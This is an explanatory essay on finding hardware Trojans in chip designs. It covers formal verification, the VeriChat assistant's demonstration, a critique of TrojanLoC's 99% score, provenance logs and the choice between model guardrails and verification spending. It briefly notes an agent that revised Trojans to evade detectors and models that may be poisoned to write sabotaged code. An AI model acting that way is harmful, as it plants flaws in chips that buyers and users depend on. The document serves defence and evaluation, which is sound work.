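Formal verification can check a design without a clean copy to compare it with. An engineer writes a property that the design must always satisfy, such as "the secret key never affects this output", and a solver searches for a sequence of inputs that violates it. If the solver finds one, the engineer can replay it to see how the property fails. A proof that no such sequence exists covers every possible trigger, but only for that property, so a Trojan that leaks the key through a different output would pass.

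Large designs are the main difficulty. A block with *n* one-bit registers has up to 2*ⁿ* internal states, so 300 registers allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Solvers avoid visiting the states one by one, but they can still run out of time or memory. Engineers therefore often search only a limited number of clock cycles after a reset, which misses any trigger that takes longer to activate. They can instead let the solver start from any internal state, but it may then report violations from states that the chip never reaches.

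Some properties also involve several modules. The survey *Large Language Models and Attention-Based AI for Hardware Design and Security* (2025) argues that the security of a whole chip depends on the specification and on how modules work together, so checking modules separately isn't enough. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) found no security work using language models that was designed for chips assembled from several pieces of silicon.

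Language models can help engineers write properties and run the tools. *VeriChat* (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that searches the web and a library of 28,221 articles, answers questions and runs open-source EDA tools on a user's design. An expert checked its answers to 40 questions without knowing which system had written them, and found 87.73% of its factual claims correct. The best of eight commercial chatbots scored more than 23 percentage points lower. VeriChat also declined to elaborate on 23 of 25 invented concepts. Neither test measured how well it finds Trojans.

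The evidence on Trojans comes from a single demonstration, in which VeriChat received a small encryption block containing a Trojan that leaked the key. The synthesis report showed seven more one-bit storage elements than the block should have needed. VeriChat then wrote a simulation that activated the Trojan, and a formal check reported a violation on the third attempt.

The demonstration was easier than a real inspection. One of the extra storage elements had "trojan" in its name, and the formal property used the trigger condition that VeriChat had already found in the code. The solver reported a violation at step 1 of its search, although the trigger needs several inputs in a row, so it may have started from a state that the chip couldn't reach after a reset. The simulation is therefore better evidence of the leak than the formal result. Saha and colleagues report no detection rate or false-alarm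 rate for Trojans.

VeriChat mainly used GPT-4o and GPT-5, which run on OpenAI's servers. A company with confidential RTL code would have to either send it to those servers or connect its own model, which VeriChat allows.

### TrojanLoC's 99%

Xiao and colleagues trained a detector, TrojanLoC, on TrojanInS, their dataset of designs altered by GPT-4.1. A language model with extra training on RTL code converts each word or symbol in a module into a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. TrojanLoC averages these lists, compresses the average to 128 numbers and passes it to a set of decision trees, which classify the module as clean or altered. To find the suspicious lines, it does the same for each line and also uses information from the neighbouring lines and the whole module.

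The best versions reached an F1 score of 0.99 on altered modules. If *P* is the share of alarms that are correct (precision) and *R* the share of Trojans found (recall), then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If precision and recall are both 0.99, F1 is 0.99. But the score depends heavily on how common Trojans are in the test, and about 80% of the modules in TrojanInS contain one. A program that flagged every module would have a precision of about 0.8 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 0.89, while one of the rival detectors in the study scored 0.88.

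Real chips have far fewer Trojans. The published precision and recall imply that TrojanLoC wrongly flags roughly 4% of clean modules. In a chip with 1,000 modules, one of them altered, it would raise about 40 false alarms and probably flag the altered module too. A flagged module in that chip would therefore have about a 2% chance of containing a Trojan, not 99%. The tool would still be useful, because a team can read 41 modules much faster than 1,000. Xiao and colleagues also report that the altered lines consistently rank among the most suspicious 3 to 5%.

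### Trojans unlike the training examples

The training and test modules both come from TrojanInS, so their Trojans have the same source. The two sets may also share designs, since each clean file has four altered versions. If the team split the files at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, the chance that a test file had no other version of its design in the training set was only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The detector could then do well partly by recognising designs it had seen.

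It may also have learned to recognise GPT-4.1's writing. GPT-4.1 edited every altered file but none of the clean ones, so its style would predict a Trojan almost perfectly. A chip company whose engineers use language models every day would then get false alarms on much of their honest work. Having GPT-4.1 make harmless changes to some clean files, and including those files in both sets, would fix this.

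Results from other detectors give reason for caution. GHOST's Trojans evaded a detector that had done well on Trust-Hub, and Knechtel and colleagues cite an 83% evasion rate for Trojans that an agent repeatedly revised to evade a detector. *TrojanWhisper* tested whether general-purpose models from 2024 could find Trojans in small designs. When the researchers altered the code's appearance, Gemini 1.5 Pro still detected every Trojan, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 missed some, and all three became worse at locating them.

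Reviews repeat TrojanLoC's 99% figure without a new test on other Trojans. A buyer should ask for results on designs and Trojans made by people who did not help train the detector. The buyer's engineers could also plant 50 Trojans in copies of their company's own blocks and mix them with several hundred clean modules, including some written by a language model. Nobody should tune the detector on that set, because it would no longer be a valid test.

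### Records and final approval

A change log shows where a circuit came from, though not what it does. For each change, the company should record the author, the reason, the approver and, if a model wrote the code, the model's name and version. If the company later learns that a model was poisoned, it can find every block that the model wrote or changed. If it finds one Trojan, it can review everything else from the same account.

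Agents make it less obvious who is responsible for a change. According to TechInformed, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends deciding, before connecting an agent to real data, who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it.

Before manufacture, someone outside the design team should approve an exact set of RTL files. A separate team then generates the netlist from those files and uses equivalence checks to confirm that the layout still matches them. Otherwise, an engineer could get a clean file approved and replace it before the tape-out. The approver must be able to delay the tape-out.

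A dishonest integrator's approval is worthless, so an outside auditor with access to the RTL code would have to approve the design instead. Most buyers of ordinary chips have too little bargaining power to demand such an audit.

### Limits on models or better verification

Open-weight models are the strongest reason to spend on verification first, because a good check on the design can catch a Trojan even when no provider saw the request. Unlike limits on models, verification also finds accidental flaws, so the money isn't wasted if no one attempts sabotage.

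On the other hand, a provider can apply a limit to millions of users at once, while each chip company has to pay for its own verification. A small company may have no formal verification specialist. When the owner of the design is the attacker, there may be no honest verification team to find the Trojan, so the model's refusal or a report from its provider could be the only obstacle to the attack.

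Knechtel and colleagues at New York University call for robust guardrails in models and for systematic attacks on detectors to find what they miss. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle how to divide a limited budget between the two.

The answer depends on how many attackers would give up, or fail, without a hosted model. Let *s* be the share who depend on one, *r* the share of those whom the limits stop, and *v* the share of the remaining Trojans that verification catches. The share of attacks that succeed is

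(1 − *sr*)(1 − *v*).

As an invented example, suppose *s* is 40%, *r* is 50% and *v* is 70%. Then 24% of attacks succeed. Perfect limits on hosted models would reduce this to 18%, while raising *v* to 80% would reduce it to 16%. If *s* were 90% instead, 16.5% of attacks would succeed. Perfect limits would then reduce this to 3%, while raising *v* to 80% would reduce it only to 11%.

Nobody has measured *s* for hardware Trojans, and it probably falls each time a more capable open-weight model appears. A chip company can't do much about *s* or *r*, but it controls *v*, so it should spend most of its money on verification. A model provider can restrict its own model but rarely sees the finished design.
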